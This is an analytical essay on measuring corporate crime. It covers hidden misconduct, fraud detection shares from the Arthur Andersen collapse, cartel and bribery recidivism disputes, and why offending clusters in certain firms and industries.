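In *The frequency of corporate misconduct* (2019), Harvard Business School professor Eugene Soltes compared the confidential misconduct files of three Fortune 500 multinationals with public enforcement records. He got access to the files through a benchmarking exercise, under a non-disclosure agreement. The companies had about 96,000 employees on average, and none had recently faced criminal or serious civil sanctions.

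Allegations reached senior managers through hotlines and the legal, compliance and human resources departments. A case counted as substantiated if the company looked into the allegation and concluded that it had merit. No agency or court had to agree, so these cases are not recorded offences in the sense used here.

According to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Study Finds Major Corporations Engage in Wrongdoing Twice A Week*, the companies substantiated an average of 128 cases each in 2017, or about one every three days and one for every 750 employees. Eighteen involved bribery, 16 involved fraud in accounting or financial reporting, and the other 94 included environmental violations, abuse of workers' rights and problems with suppliers.

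Hardly any of this became public. None of the three companies appeared that year in the records of the Justice Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission or securities fraud lawsuits. Violation Tracker had an average of two entries for each company, or one for every 64 internal cases. Soltes also calculated that the average company has a violation in the broadest public data only once in 1,586 days, or a little over four years. The three companies' rate of internal cases is more than 500 times higher than that, but the average company is presumably much smaller than these three. The ratio of 64 to one is fairer because it compares internal and public cases at the same companies.

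Because three companies are a tiny sample, Soltes checked his result against data from NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines for thousands of companies. Its clients received 1.4 reports for every 100 employees, or 1,344 a year at a company with 96,000. About 18.5 per cent of reports concerned the kinds of misconduct he was counting, and companies substantiated half of all reports, which gives 124 cases. This is close to 128 partly by luck, because the NAVEX figure leaves out cases that employees took to a manager instead of the hotline, and a giant company may not get as many reports per employee as the others.

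Some of the 128 cases may be offences against the company, such as a buyer taking kickbacks from a supplier, which the usual definition of corporate offending excludes. Others may have been too small for any regulator to act on. On the other hand, the files omit any offences the companies did not discover.

Soltes concludes that enforcement records "cannot identify which firms do – or do not – engage in misconduct". A researcher who relied on Justice Department and SEC records would have classed all three companies as non-offenders, although their own investigators had substantiated an average of 34 cases of bribery or accounting fraud at each. Comparing "offenders" with "non-offenders" would therefore compare companies that were caught with all the others. If the "offenders" turned out to be larger, for instance, size might make companies more likely to be caught but have little to do with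 whether they offend.

Undetected and unprosecuted offences are a good reason to distrust a clean record. Public records can still be used to compare how much companies offend if their offences are about equally likely to come to light. Internal files would not settle that comparison either, because a company whose employees trust the hotline will substantiate more cases than one whose employees are afraid to use it.

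### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimated the share of corporate fraud that goes undetected, without inside access to companies. Until 2001 Arthur Andersen was one of the five biggest accounting firms and audited about a fifth of large American public companies, including the energy company Enron. When Enron's accounts turned out to be false, Andersen collapsed and its clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to check the books carefully, and journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were looking for the next Enron among these companies.

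Andersen's former clients therefore got unusually close scrutiny for reasons that had little to do with their own conduct. Dyck and colleagues compared 353 of them with 2,404 companies that had other auditors, all with assets above $750 million. They counted only frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the prospect of extra scrutiny could not have deterred those frauds.

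Suppose that the same share *F* of companies was committing fraud whoever audited them, and that a fraud ordinarily has a chance *d* of being detected. The share of companies exposed among those with other auditors is then *F* × *d*. If the scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposed every fraud, the share exposed among them is *F*. Dividing the first share by the second gives the detection share, *d*, and both figures are public.

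One example uses restatements, which are corrections to a company's published accounts. The researchers left out those that fixed clerical errors. Their results imply that about 51 of the 353 former Andersen clients (14.4 per cent) had to restate, compared with 117 of the other 2,404 (4.9 per cent). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives a detection share of 0.34.

The researchers did the same for three other measures: frauds that auditors exposed, SEC enforcement releases on accounting, and securities class actions, which are lawsuits by shareholders who say a company misled them. The last two columns of the table apply the correction described below.

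| Measure | Companies on record in an average year (%) | Detection share | Corrected rate, own detection share (%) | Corrected rate, detection share of 0.33 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds exposed by auditors | 0.8 | 0.29 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| SEC accounting enforcement | 2.6 | 0.52 | 5.1 | 8.0 |
| Restatements | 13.5 | 0.34 | 40.0 | 40.6 |
| Securities class actions | 3.4 | 0.47 | 7.2 | 10.2 |

Their best estimate of the detection share is 0.33, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45. The estimate combines restatements and frauds exposed by auditors, because a new auditor is most likely to catch these two types.

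The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies to begin with. The researchers tested this assumption, which may seem doubtful given Enron, by comparing the groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000, and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. They also repeated the experiment for frauds that came to light from 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have worn off, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. However, the estimated detection share for class actions was still 0.63 in those years, and with only 53 cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

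The auditor measure is the least reliable. It rests on 21 frauds, about seven of them at former Andersen clients. If two of those seven had stayed hidden, the detection share would have been 0.41 instead of 0.29. When the researchers removed communication and transport companies from the sample, the share doubled to 0.59. The estimate for restatements barely changed whichever industry or region they removed, so confidence in the one-third figure should rest mostly on that estimate.

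### Correcting a recorded rate

Since the recorded rate is the true rate multiplied by the chance of detection, the true rate is the recorded rate divided by that chance:

true rate = recorded rate / chance of detection

Dyck and colleagues estimate that about one large public company in ten was committing securities fraud in any given year from 1998 to 2005. In an average year, 3.39 per cent of these companies were committing a fraud that later led to a class action and a settlement. Dividing that figure by 0.332, the estimated share of frauds that are detected, gives 10.2 per cent. The ends of the confidence interval for that share give 7 and 14 per cent.

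The tenth of companies committing fraud each year includes many that started in an earlier year, because the average fraud in the class action data lasted nearly two years. The cases settled without any court finding the companies guilty, partly because directors' and officers' insurance does not pay if a court convicts the people it covers.

Dyck and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound, because some frauds at Andersen's former clients probably stayed hidden. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80 per cent of the frauds at those companies, the detection share would be 0.27 and the corrected rate about 13 per cent. The scandals probably also made people look harder at companies that Andersen had never audited, which would make the estimate too low as well.

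But the 10 per cent estimate also depends on correcting the class-action figures with the detection share for accounting problems, rather than the 0.47 found for class actions. The researchers' reason is that a new auditor would not spot, say, a company that was fixing prices and had failed to tell its shareholders. That is plausible, but lawyers who watch for sudden falls in share prices may be better at finding securities fraud than auditors are at finding false accounts. If so, the corrected rate would be nearer to 7 per cent, and 10 per cent would not be a lower bound.

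Other methods have given higher figures. In a survey cited by Dyck and colleagues, 169 chief financial officers estimated that 18 per cent of companies misrepresented their performance. Anastasia Zakolyukina used a statistical model to estimate that 73 per cent of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that the chance of detection is 6 per cent. These studies define manipulation more loosely, but they show how much the corrected rate depends on the chance of detection, which nobody can observe directly.

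Dividing by the chance of detection works for the number of offences, but not in general for the share of companies that offend. Clinard and Yeager found cases against 60 per cent of their companies, and dividing that by 0.33 gives 182 per cent, which is impossible. The 0.33 is the chance that a particular fraud comes to light, and a company with many offences is more likely to have at least one detected. If it commits five and each has a one in three chance of detection, the chance that at least one ends up on record is 87 per cent. The division does work for the share of companies when the offence is one that a company rarely commits more than once at a time.

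A detection share for one kind of offence also cannot be applied to another. Roughly one in 64 cases of misconduct in Soltes's files became public, compared with about one in three securities frauds. The two results are compatible, because a fraud that ends in a settlement of millions of dollars is much harder to hide than a small bribe that a compliance officer deals with internally. We can infer little from either figure about unreported spills or unpaid overtime.

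The correction also multiplies any false accusations. If a fifth of the class actions involved no fraud, removing them would lower the recorded rate to 2.7 per cent. With the same detection share, the corrected rate would fall from 10.2 to 8.2 per cent.

### Who reaches criminal court

Authorities may choose not to prosecute an offence they have detected, and only a small and unusual group of organisations ends up before a criminal court. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's review, *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022), covers the 4,946 organisations sentenced in federal courts from 1992 to 2021, about 165 a year. Of these, 70.4 per cent had fewer than 50 employees and 92.2 per cent were private companies.

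Most sentenced organisations are still small. The Commission's *Sentenced Organization Size* for the 2025 fiscal year shows that 65.7 per cent had fewer than 50 employees and 19.4 per cent had 1,000 or more, compared with 71.8 and 7.7 per cent in 2024. The rise among large organisations involved small numbers, from six to 21. The Commission counted only eight openly traded corporations among the 110 organisations sentenced in 2025, or 7.3 per cent.

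More than nine in ten American employers have fewer than 50 workers, so small firms are under-represented among the sentenced. Companies with 1,000 or more employees are well under 1 per cent of employers, yet made up between 8 and 19 per cent of the organisations sentenced in those two years. It does not follow that small companies are the main corporate criminals.

The sentencing data also omit many large companies that prosecutors pursued. *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, the Texas Law Review study, describes how the Justice Department increasingly settles with companies through agreements that defer or drop prosecution. A company that keeps to such an agreement normally avoids a conviction and a sentence, so the Commission does not count it. There were 101 of these agreements in 2015, about ten times as many as in 2005, and settlements have grown most among the largest companies. Convicted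 organisations are mostly small private firms partly because larger companies can often negotiate a settlement instead.

### When enforcement falls

The correction also gives a wrong estimate if the chance of detection or punishment changes and the researcher keeps using the old figure. Suppose that 10.2 per cent of companies commit fraud every year, but the chance of detection drops from 0.33 to 0.20. The recorded rate falls from 3.4 to 2.0 per cent. A researcher who still divided by 0.33 would estimate that about 6 per cent of companies were committing fraud, when the true rate was still 10.2 per cent.

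Something like this may be happening in the United States. Federal penalties against companies fell sharply in 2025, after a change of administration. That February, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to open no new cases, apart from individual exceptions, under the main American law against bribing foreign officials for 180 days while it reviewed its guidelines. The number of new bribery cases would fall from that date even if companies paid as many bribes as before, and weaker enforcement gives them less reason not to pay them.

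The number of organisations sentenced has not fallen so far. The Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* lists 80 for the 2024 fiscal year and 110 for 2025, which ended in September. But a sentence can come years after an investigation starts, so many of the 2025 cases must have begun under the previous administration. Any cases that prosecutors dropped or never opened in 2025 would be missing mainly from the sentencing figures for 2026 and later. Penalties and sentences therefore suggest opposite trends in corporate crime for 2025, and neither measures how much of it occurred.

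The earlier decline is better documented. Federal prosecutions of corporations fell by 29 per cent between 2004 and 2014, and in 2018 there were only 99 convictions, the lowest number on record. In *Corporate Crime and Punishment* the researchers argued that enforcement figures are a poor guide to crime and looked for other indicators that might track it, or proxies. They used three:

- reports that banks must file when they suspect a crime, limited to those that named the institution's own insiders
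- complaints from customers to the federal consumer finance bureau
- tips from whistleblowers to the SEC

All three indicators rose during the 2010s, while prosecutions fell or stayed flat. The researchers concluded that corporate crime had probably increased, though they acknowledged that each indicator measures reporting as well as misconduct. Whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers in large cases, so more may have come forward as news of the awards spread. The bureau does not check whether customers' complaints have merit. Banks' reports had already jumped once, after a 2001 anti-terrorism law that did not change the banks' own reporting duties.

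The researchers' main reply was that the figures did not all move together. Complaints about mortgages fell after mid-2016, for example, while complaints about other products rose, which would be odd if customers had simply got used to complaining. That rules out a general habit of complaining as the only explanation, but customers may also learn about the bureau at different times for different products. The evidence for a rise in corporate crime is fairly weak, but it is good enough to show that a fall in prosecutions cannot be read as a fall in crime.

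### Uneven detection and concentration

If every offence were equally likely to be detected, recorded offences would understate the total but still rank companies roughly correctly. Uneven detection can distort the ranking in either direction. Suppose ten companies commit ten offences each, and regulators detect 60 per cent of the offences at two closely watched companies and 5 per cent at the other eight. The two watched companies would have 12 of the 16 recorded offences, so 20 per cent of companies would appear to commit 75 per cent of the offences when they really commit 20 per cent.

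Suppose that two of ten companies commit 50 offences each and the other eight commit five each, so that the two commit 71 per cent of the offences. If those two hide their offences so well that regulators detect only 5 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent of the other companies' offences, each of the ten will average 2.5 recorded offences and the concentration will not appear in the records.

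*Corporate Crime and Punishment* found that 51 of 272 publicly traded parent companies, or 19 per cent, were prosecuted more than once between 2001 and 2018, and that most of these were very large. This may partly reflect prosecutors' choice of targets, since, as the paper points out, a case against a famous company may bring them more attention than one against an obscure company. Large companies also have more lawyers and more complicated accounts, which could help them hide offences.

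The Andersen experiment allows a rough test of how much of the difference between large and small companies comes from uneven detection. During the detection period, class actions exposed fraud at about 2 per cent of large companies that Andersen had not audited and 0.5 per cent of small ones, a ratio of four to one. But the estimated detection share was 0.47 for large companies and only 0.29 for small ones, because lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company. Corrected for this, the rates are about 4.3 and 1.7 per cent, a ratio of 2.5 to one. Uneven detection therefore explains part of the difference in this case, but not all of it. This result applies only to class actions. For SEC enforcement and restatements, the detection shares of large and small companies were much closer.

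Christopher Parsons, a finance professor, and his co-authors also used Andersen's former clients to test whether differences between places reflect how companies behave. *The Geography of Financial Misconduct* (2015) reports that rates of financial misconduct varied from one American city to another. The cities ranked in much the same order when the researchers looked only at companies that had lost Andersen as their auditor, for which the chance of detection was probably similar everywhere. This suggests that the variation was not just due to more alert regulators in some cities. Cities with more financial misconduct also tended to have more political corruption, which authorities outside the city prosecute. These findings are evidence that at least some clustering of recorded offences comes from what companies do, but a comparison of cities cannot show whether the same is true of the few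 companies at the top of a list of offenders.

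## Whether punished companies offend again

Recidivism, unlike repeat offending, requires a new offence after a sanction. To count it, a researcher needs to know when each offence began and when an authority acted, but lists of penalties usually give only the second date. Estimates of how many punished companies offend again therefore depend heavily on whether they count recidivism or repeat offending, most of all in price-fixing.

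### Price-fixing: 389 companies or none

A cartel is a group of competing companies that secretly agree on prices, bids or who serves which customers. In *Recidivism Revealed* (2010), the economist John Connor compiled data on international cartels that authorities or private plaintiffs had uncovered between 1990 and 2009. He found that 389 companies, or 18.4 per cent of those he could name, had taken part in more than one. Most had been in exactly two, but 52 had been in seven or more, and the French oil company Total had been in 27. Connor called all 389 recidivists and concluded that penalties were too low.

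Three US Justice Department officials, Werden, Hammond and Barnett (2011), disagreed. In *Recidivism Eliminated*, they searched American records for companies convicted of price-fixing after 23 July 1999 that then joined another cartel the department prosecuted. They found none. They chose that date because it was when an American court first sent a foreign executive to prison for taking part in an international cartel, and they credit such sentences with ending repeat offending.

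The dispute was still going in January 2026. *Recidivism, Multiple Offending, and Serial Offending in Antitrust* (PYMNTS, 2026) repeated that the United States appears to have had no antitrust recidivism since 1999, though it "once was common". Lawyers at Morrison Foerster (2026) argued that true recidivism was uncommon and that many repeat prosecutions concerned overlapping conspiracies. Ratner and Madiraju, in *99 antitrust problems*, wanted higher fines for repeat offenders whichever definition the authorities used. All of these writers have a stake in the dispute. The department was assessing its own work, Morrison Foerster defends companies, and Ratner and Madiraju's firm, Hausfeld, sues them.

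Connor covered cartels anywhere in the world from 1990, while the department covered American convictions from 1999, so differences in definition don't explain all of the gap between their findings. Ratner and Madiraju mistakenly write that the two drew opposite conclusions from the same data.

Connor's count of recidivists included companies that had been in several cartels at the same time. He also attributed the past offences of any business a company had bought to the parent. Hoechst and Rhône-Poulenc, which merged in 1999, had each fixed the prices of vitamins, so his method would make the merged company a recidivist even if it had never joined a cartel itself.

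Levenstein, Marvão and Suslow (2015), in *Serial Collusion in Context*, set out what happens when researchers apply different definitions to the same companies.

| Data | Companies | In more than one cartel | Started a new cartel after an investigation or indictment | Started a new cartel after a fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor, worldwide, 1990–2009 | 2,114 | 389 (18.4%) | | |
| Marvão, European Union, 1998–2014 | 510 | 89 (17.5%) | 10 (2.0%) | 5 (1.0%) |
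| Levenstein and Suslow, United States, 1961–2013 | 2,054 | 113 (5.5%) | 14 (0.7%) | |

In the European data, changing only the definition cuts the rate from 17.5 to 1 per cent. The American figures are preliminary, and they are probably too low because the researchers did not trace companies that had changed their names. The European figure of 1 per cent is probably too low as well, since a company that the European Commission first fined in 2013 had hardly any time to start another cartel and get caught.

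*Serial Offenders* (2015), a paper that the United States submitted to the OECD, describes a policy that helps explain why so many companies have several cartels on record but so few started one after a fine. Under this policy, called "amnesty plus", a company that pleads guilty to fixing the price of one product pays a lower fine if it also reports a cartel in another, and it escapes prosecution for the second. If it doesn't report the second cartel and the Justice Department finds out, it pays a higher fine. Each confession leads to cases against the other members, who may have more cartels to report. A company that fixed the prices of several products in the same years can therefore face a series of charges over a decade.

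### Akzo Nobel and ABB

Researchers on both sides of the dispute discuss the Dutch chemicals company Akzo Nobel. Connor counts 16 cartels involving the company, although the two periods in his table add up to 18. Levenstein and colleagues list nine cartels for which the European Commission took action against it. Werden and colleagues list two American convictions and report no recidivism.

Eight of Akzo's nine European cartels had ended by 2000, before the Commission first fined it in 2001. They show that Akzo fixed the prices of many products at once, which is arguably worse than relapsing once, but they can't show that a fine failed to change its behaviour. The ninth cartel, in calcium carbide, can show this, because Akzo joined it in 2004, three years after the first fine and while the Commission was still pursuing the company over another product. The list records both full immunity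 and a payment of €17.4 million for Akzo in that case, so one of the entries must be wrong.

In the United States, a court sentenced one Akzo business in July 2001 for a cartel in monochloroacetic acid, and another in 2006 for a cartel in hydrogen peroxide. Akzo took part in the second cartel from July 1998 to December 2001. Werden and colleagues do not count this as a relapse, because Akzo joined the second cartel before its first conviction. But Akzo kept fixing prices for more than four months after the first sentence, so the punishment does not seem to have deterred it. The European Commission's guidelines cover a company that "continues or repeats" an infringement after an authority has ruled against it, so continuing an old cartel can count as a repeat offence under them.

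ABB, a Swiss engineering group, is a clearer case. The Commission fined it in 1998 for a cartel in insulated pipes. In 1999 ABB joined two more, in power transformers and power cables, and it stayed until 2004 in a fourth that had begun in 1988. ABB does not appear in the American count, which covers only cartels prosecuted in the United States.

Another member of the pipes cartel offended again in Germany. According to Connor, the company contacted its competitors again from 2000, while the appeal against the Commission's decision was still pending, and submitted rigged bids between 2001 and 2004. A Munich court sent the man behind the scheme to prison for 34 months. Because a national court dealt with the second offence, a count limited to the Commission's fines would not include it.

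### What the zero can show

The American count includes a repeat offence only if both the conviction and the later cartel came after July 1999 and the department had prosecuted the later cartel by September 2011. Akzo's second conviction came almost eight years after it had joined the cartel, so a company that reoffended in 2007 might easily not have been caught in time. The 2026 article makes the same claim with more than 14 further years of prosecutions, which answers much of this objection.

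It does not account for undiscovered cartels. Ratner and Madiraju cite estimates that fewer than 20 per cent of cartels are detected in the United States and Europe. If five convicted companies had each joined a new cartel and the department had a 20 per cent chance of catching each, the chance of it catching none would be 0.8^5, or about 33 per cent. With ten companies it would still be 11 per cent. The odds may be different for companies with a record, because prosecutors may watch them more closely but the companies may also have learned to hide better. Werden and colleagues do not say how many companies were convicted after July 1999, so the zero has no denominator either.

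The claim that prison sentences ended recidivism is less well supported than the count itself. The American data that Levenstein and colleagues report contain only 14 recidivists, all caught again before 2000. Such a small number is hard to reconcile with the statement that recidivism was once common. It also works out to about one every three years, and at that rate we would expect about four between July 1999 and September 2011.

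However, the same data contain nearly ten cartels a year formed between 1961 and 1992 and only about 3.5 a year formed later, partly because recent cartels take time to discover. If the number of recidivists fell in proportion, we would expect about 1.6 in the later period, and the chance of seeing none would be *e*^(−1.6), or about 20 per cent. Stiffer penalties may well have reduced reoffending, but a fall from very few recidivists to none is weak evidence that they did.

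Connor's evidence that companies do not learn has different flaws. He took the leading companies on his list that authorities had sanctioned in the 1990s and found that none avoided cartels in the next ten years. But his table sorts cartels by when they ended, so a company that joined one in 1991 and left in 2000 appears to have offended again after a fine in 1998, when it may only have been slow to leave. The list also includes only companies that had been in at least seven cartels, and any company that stopped after its first fine would probably have had too few to qualify.

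He also reported that recidivism was rising. The share of companies with more than one cartel was 11.3 per cent in an earlier edition of his data, which ended four years sooner. But companies caught once by then had four more years to be caught again, so the share would tend to rise even if their behaviour stayed the same.

Connor gives a better reply to the department's count of zero in a later abstract, posted by Competition Policy International. He reports finding about 20 companies that appear to meet the strictest American legal test for a higher fine as repeat offenders. If he is right, the department has been overlooking them. The counts may differ because the sentencing guidelines apply when a company commits *any part* of an offence within ten years of a similar conviction, while Werden and colleagues counted only companies that joined a new cartel. Akzo's extra months in the hydrogen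 peroxide cartel might therefore meet the legal test without adding to the department's count.

### Foreign bribery

ABB has also faced enforcement three times under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the 1977 American law against bribing foreign officials. In 2004 two of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty over payments in Nigeria. In 2010 another subsidiary pleaded guilty over bribes paid between 1997 and 2004 to officials at Mexico's state electricity company. In 2022 ABB settled a case over bribes in South Africa between 2014 and 2017.

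Under Connor's method, these are three offences by a recidivist. Under the department's method for cartels, the Mexican case would not count as reoffending, because that scheme began long before the 2004 pleas. The South African case would count, because the bribes started a decade after the first sanction and four years after the second.

After the Commission fined ABB over the pipes cartel in 1998, the company committed a different kind of offence by paying bribes in Mexico. Both sides in the cartel dispute count only price-fixing that follows price-fixing, so a company that moved from cartels to bribery after a fine would not appear as a repeat offender in either count.

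Companies besides ABB have settled more than one bribery case. The software company Oracle settled cases in 2012 and 2022, and the steel-pipe maker Tenaris in 2011 and 2022. Punished companies sometimes bribe again, but these examples are little help in estimating how often. An estimate would require a list of every company sanctioned under the Act, the dates of any later bribes, and some allowance for undetected bribes.

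The last of these is a serious problem because bribery is often hard to detect. Oded (2018), in *Trumping Recidivism*, explains that this is why the Justice Department in November 2017 adopted a policy of offering large benefits to companies that report their own corruption. A company that strengthened its internal checks after one case may be more likely to find and report the next bribe than a company that has never been investigated. Some repeat cases may therefore come from companies that got better at catching their own staff.

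### Fifteen per cent of settlements

Public Citizen's *Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell to a Record Low* reports that 15 per cent of federal agreements to defer or drop the prosecution of large corporations involve repeat offenders, most of them multinationals. The consumer group does not define a repeat offender or give the number of agreements behind the figure. The Justice Department gave a similar estimate in October 2021, when Lisa Monaco, then deputy attorney general, said that 10 to 20 per cent of significant corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled with the department before. She later announced that the department would disfavour successive agreements with the same company.

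It is tempting to conclude that about 15 per cent of companies that settle will offend again. But the figure is a share of *settlements*, and the reoffending rate is a share of *sanctioned companies*. Suppose that prosecutors reach 100 settlements, of which 15 are with companies that have been sanctioned before. The reoffending rate could be any of these:

| Where the 15 repeat settlements come from | Sanctioned companies | Companies that came back | Reoffending rate |
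|---|---|---|---|
| 15 companies that settled twice | 85 | 15 | 18% |
| 3 companies that settled six times each | 85 | 3 | 3.5% |
| 15 companies out of 1,000 that had earlier been fined or convicted | 1,000 | 15 | 1.5% |

The share of settlements that involve repeat offenders can also understate the reoffending rate. If prosecutors settle with 20 companies in one decade and ten of them offend again, the reoffending rate is 50 per cent. If prosecutors then reach 200 settlements in the next decade, including one with each of those ten companies, only 5 per cent of the new settlements involve repeat offenders. Public Citizen's table shows similar growth in the department's agreements, from 14 in the four fiscal years of George W. Bush's first term to 102 in those of his second.

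*Corporate Crime and Punishment* found that 19 per cent of publicly traded parent companies had been prosecuted more than once. This is close to Public Citizen's figure, but it is a share of companies, which makes it closer to a reoffending rate. However, it can include companies whose second offence came before their first prosecution.

The share of settlements that involve repeat offenders also depends on what counts as a previous offence. If any fine from a regulator counted, nearly every settlement with a very large company would qualify, since all 50 of the highest-revenue American corporations had several violations in five years. The share would be far smaller if only earlier agreements with prosecutors counted.

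To measure reoffending, a researcher would have to follow every company that settled in a given year for the same length of time, counting only offences that began after the settlement. Public Citizen lists 17 agreements in the 2024 fiscal year, with companies such as Morgan Stanley and eBay. Nobody can calculate a five-year reoffending rate for them before 2029, and even then it would leave out undiscovered offences.

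## Why offending clusters in some firms and industries

The table compares the main counts.

| Companies counted | Period | What counts as an offence | Companies with at least one | Concentration | Leading industries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 largest American industrial and trading companies (Sutherland) | Whole life, about 45 years | Any adverse decision by a court or commission | 100% | 31 companies had 13 to 50 decisions each | Meat-packing |
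| 1,043 major American companies (Ross) | 1970–79 | Conviction or settlement for one of five crimes | 11% | – | Beer and liquor, as one example |
| 582 largest American companies outside finance, transport, communications and utilities (Clinard and Yeager) | 1975–76 | Case opened by any of 24 federal agencies | 60% | 8% of all manufacturers (13% of offending ones) had 52% of manufacturers' violations | Motor vehicles, drugs, oil refining |
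| 3,385 listed American companies (Simpson and colleagues) | 1996–2013 | Alleged accounting fraud, bribery, anti-competitive or environmental offence | About 15% | 2.9% of all companies offended often | – |
| 567 Dutch chemical companies | 2007–21 | Any violation that inspectors found | 94% | 11% of all companies had 34% of violations | One industry |
| 4,036 Dutch shipping businesses | 2015–20 | Any recorded violation | 66% | 9.6% (of all or of offenders) had 49% of violations | One industry |
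| 33 large Australian corporate groups | 2010–15 | Offence that a regulator or court dealt with | 27% | 9% of all groups (33% of offending ones) had 76% of offences | Finance, utilities, consumer staples |
| 50 American companies with the highest revenue (Burns and colleagues) | 2016–20 | Any recorded fine | 100% | – | – |
| About 3,000 parent companies in Violation Tracker | 2000 to early 2024 | Fine or settlement of $5,000 or more | Offenders only | Ten parents paid a third of all penalty money | Finance, drugs, oil and gas, motor vehicles |

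In every study that recorded how offences were spread, a minority of companies accounted for a disproportionate share. The proportion of companies that offended at all varies much more across studies, from 11 to 100 per cent. It tends to be high in studies that cover giant companies, long periods or minor breaches, and low in those that count only serious offences. The worst-offending industries differ between studies partly because researchers did not all study the same ones.

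In Clinard and Yeager's data, offenses were far more concentrated than chance would produce, so some companies must have been more likely than others to acquire a record. They may have been larger, faced more rules or worse market conditions, been worse run for years, or attracted more attention from enforcers. All of these explanations can be true at once, and few of the counts include the data needed to separate them.

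### Size and number of plants

A company with more plants has more places to break a rule. If that were the whole explanation, big and small companies would have the same rate of violations per plant.

A few large companies can account for a large share of violations even if they behave no worse than smaller ones. Clinard and Yeager's 582 companies had average sales of $1.7 billion, or about $990 billion in all, and the largest sold more than $45 billion. If violations were proportional to sales, that one company, less than 0.2 per cent of the sample, would have had at least 4.5 per cent of the violations.

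The evidence supports the size explanation for the number of violations but not for the rate per facility. In the study of American paper, oil and steel companies that Kluin and colleagues describe, firms with more facilities had more environmental violations but a lower rate. This can happen if violations rise more slowly than the number of facilities. For example, if violations rose with the square root of the number of facilities, a company with 100 facilities would have twice as many violations as one with 25, but only half as many per facility.

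A lower rate could mean that large companies are more careful, perhaps because they can afford specialist staff. Bartlett and colleagues cite research that found that larger, better-resourced and better-managed firms were more likely to comply with regulatory standards. But the rate would also be lower if large companies owned many minor sites with little to inspect, so it does not prove that they are more careful.

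Kluin and colleagues suggest that firms with more facilities or subsidiaries offend more because they have more opportunities to do so, the parent company may pass on a bad culture, managers may lose control of distant sites, and different sites may face different laws. The falling rate per plant is hard to reconcile with a general loss of control, which would be expected to make the average worse with each additional plant.

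Larger companies do not always have higher offence counts. Twelve of the 33 studies in the review found that larger companies were more likely to offend, but a study of 19 coal companies found no link between size and environmental violations. In the Australian figures, groups with more legal entities did not always have more offences. The three consumer staples groups, which sell necessities such as food, had 559 companies and 28 offences. The three financial groups had 127 companies and 68 offences, though 52 of those were one group's share-trading offences. The three groups in the materials sector, which includes mining, had 241 companies and no offences.

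### Density of regulation

A drug company needs official approval for its products and has to follow detailed rules on how it makes and advertises them, while a clothing manufacturer faces far fewer such rules. If the number of rules explains why offending clusters, the same industries should have long records of violations for as long as the rules remain, no matter who runs the companies.

Some American industries seem to have remained heavy offenders for decades. Motor vehicles, drugs and oil refining accounted for almost half of the violations in 1975 and 1976, while clothing and beverages had the lowest rates. In Violation Tracker, which starts in 2000, drugs, oil and gas, and motor vehicles rank second, third and fourth by total penalties. Hardly any executives from 1976 can still have been in charge by then, so particular managers probably don't explain the continuity.

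Only finance ranks higher, with $388 billion. Clinard and Yeager left out banks, so their data cannot show whether finance already led in the 1970s or rose to the top later. Penalties over the securities and mortgages behind the 2008 financial crisis equal about 60 per cent of the industry's total.

Clinard and Yeager's exclusions also affect comparisons with other countries. Bartlett and colleagues note that the leading sectors for offending in Australia differ from those in American studies, which were oil, cars and manufacturing. But all the Australian offenders were in finance, utilities, communications or consumer staples, and Clinard and Yeager had left out the first three. Patterns of offending in the two countries may therefore be more alike than they look.

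The continuity in the United States is also weaker than the rankings suggest. According to Good Jobs First, oil and gas ranks third largely because of BP's Deepwater Horizon disaster, and motor vehicles rank fourth mainly because of Volkswagen's emissions cheating. BP paid about two-thirds of the oil industry's $55.6 billion, and Volkswagen more than half of the car industry's $47 billion. Without these two companies, motor vehicles would rank eighth and oil ninth, still in the top ten even though every other industry keeps its largest payer.

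The drug industry's rank depends less on a single company. Without Johnson & Johnson's $24.5 billion, its total would be about $92 billion, still second only to finance.

Another difficulty is that the 1970s ranking was by number of violations and the recent one is by money. Violation Tracker has only 1,270 cases for drug companies and 1,100 for motor vehicle companies, compared with 6,561 for oil and gas and 13,343 for healthcare services. But many of the car and drug violations of the 1970s were recalls, which Violation Tracker leaves out unless they led to a fine. Both industries therefore rank near the top again without the recalls that did much to put them there before.

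The newer drug cases also suggest that companies offend more where there are more rules to break. Good Jobs First lists more than 60 major cases, worth about $20 billion, in which companies allegedly promoted drugs for uses that regulators had not approved. In other cases, companies allegedly reported false prices to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. Most industries have no comparable rules on approved uses or price reporting. But drug companies may also have more to gain from breaking such rules, so the cases do not prove that the rules alone explain the offending.

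More rules do not always mean more offences. Harte studied criminal cases against 100 Fortune 500 companies from 1990 to 2007 and, according to Kluin and colleagues, found that illegal behaviour decreased after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened the law on company accounts. The amount of regulation also cannot explain differences in offending between companies that face the same rules.

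### Market conditions

Companies might break the law because they are short of money or because their competitors break it. If so, offending should rise when profits are under pressure, and companies in struggling industries should offend more than those in prosperous ones.

Several studies in the 2026 review found more offending among companies with poor results or poor prospects. Simpson's research on 55 years of antitrust cases, summarised by Bartlett and colleagues, found that offences increased when unemployment was high and share prices were falling. This happened particularly under Republican presidents, which suggests that politics mattered as well as the economy.

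But other studies linked some offences to growth and high profits, the opposite of what we would expect if hardship caused them. In her 1986 study, Simpson found that one measure of industry profitability was associated with a larger number of trivial antitrust violations but fewer serious ones. A company could break the law to survive or to exploit a boom, and a study that combines both kinds of offending may find that financial conditions have no effect.

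Jamieson found that an industry's profitability predicted antitrust violations better than general economic conditions did, but she used only five years of data. The economy goes through perhaps one downturn in that time, if any, so a study that short has little chance of detecting the economy's influence.

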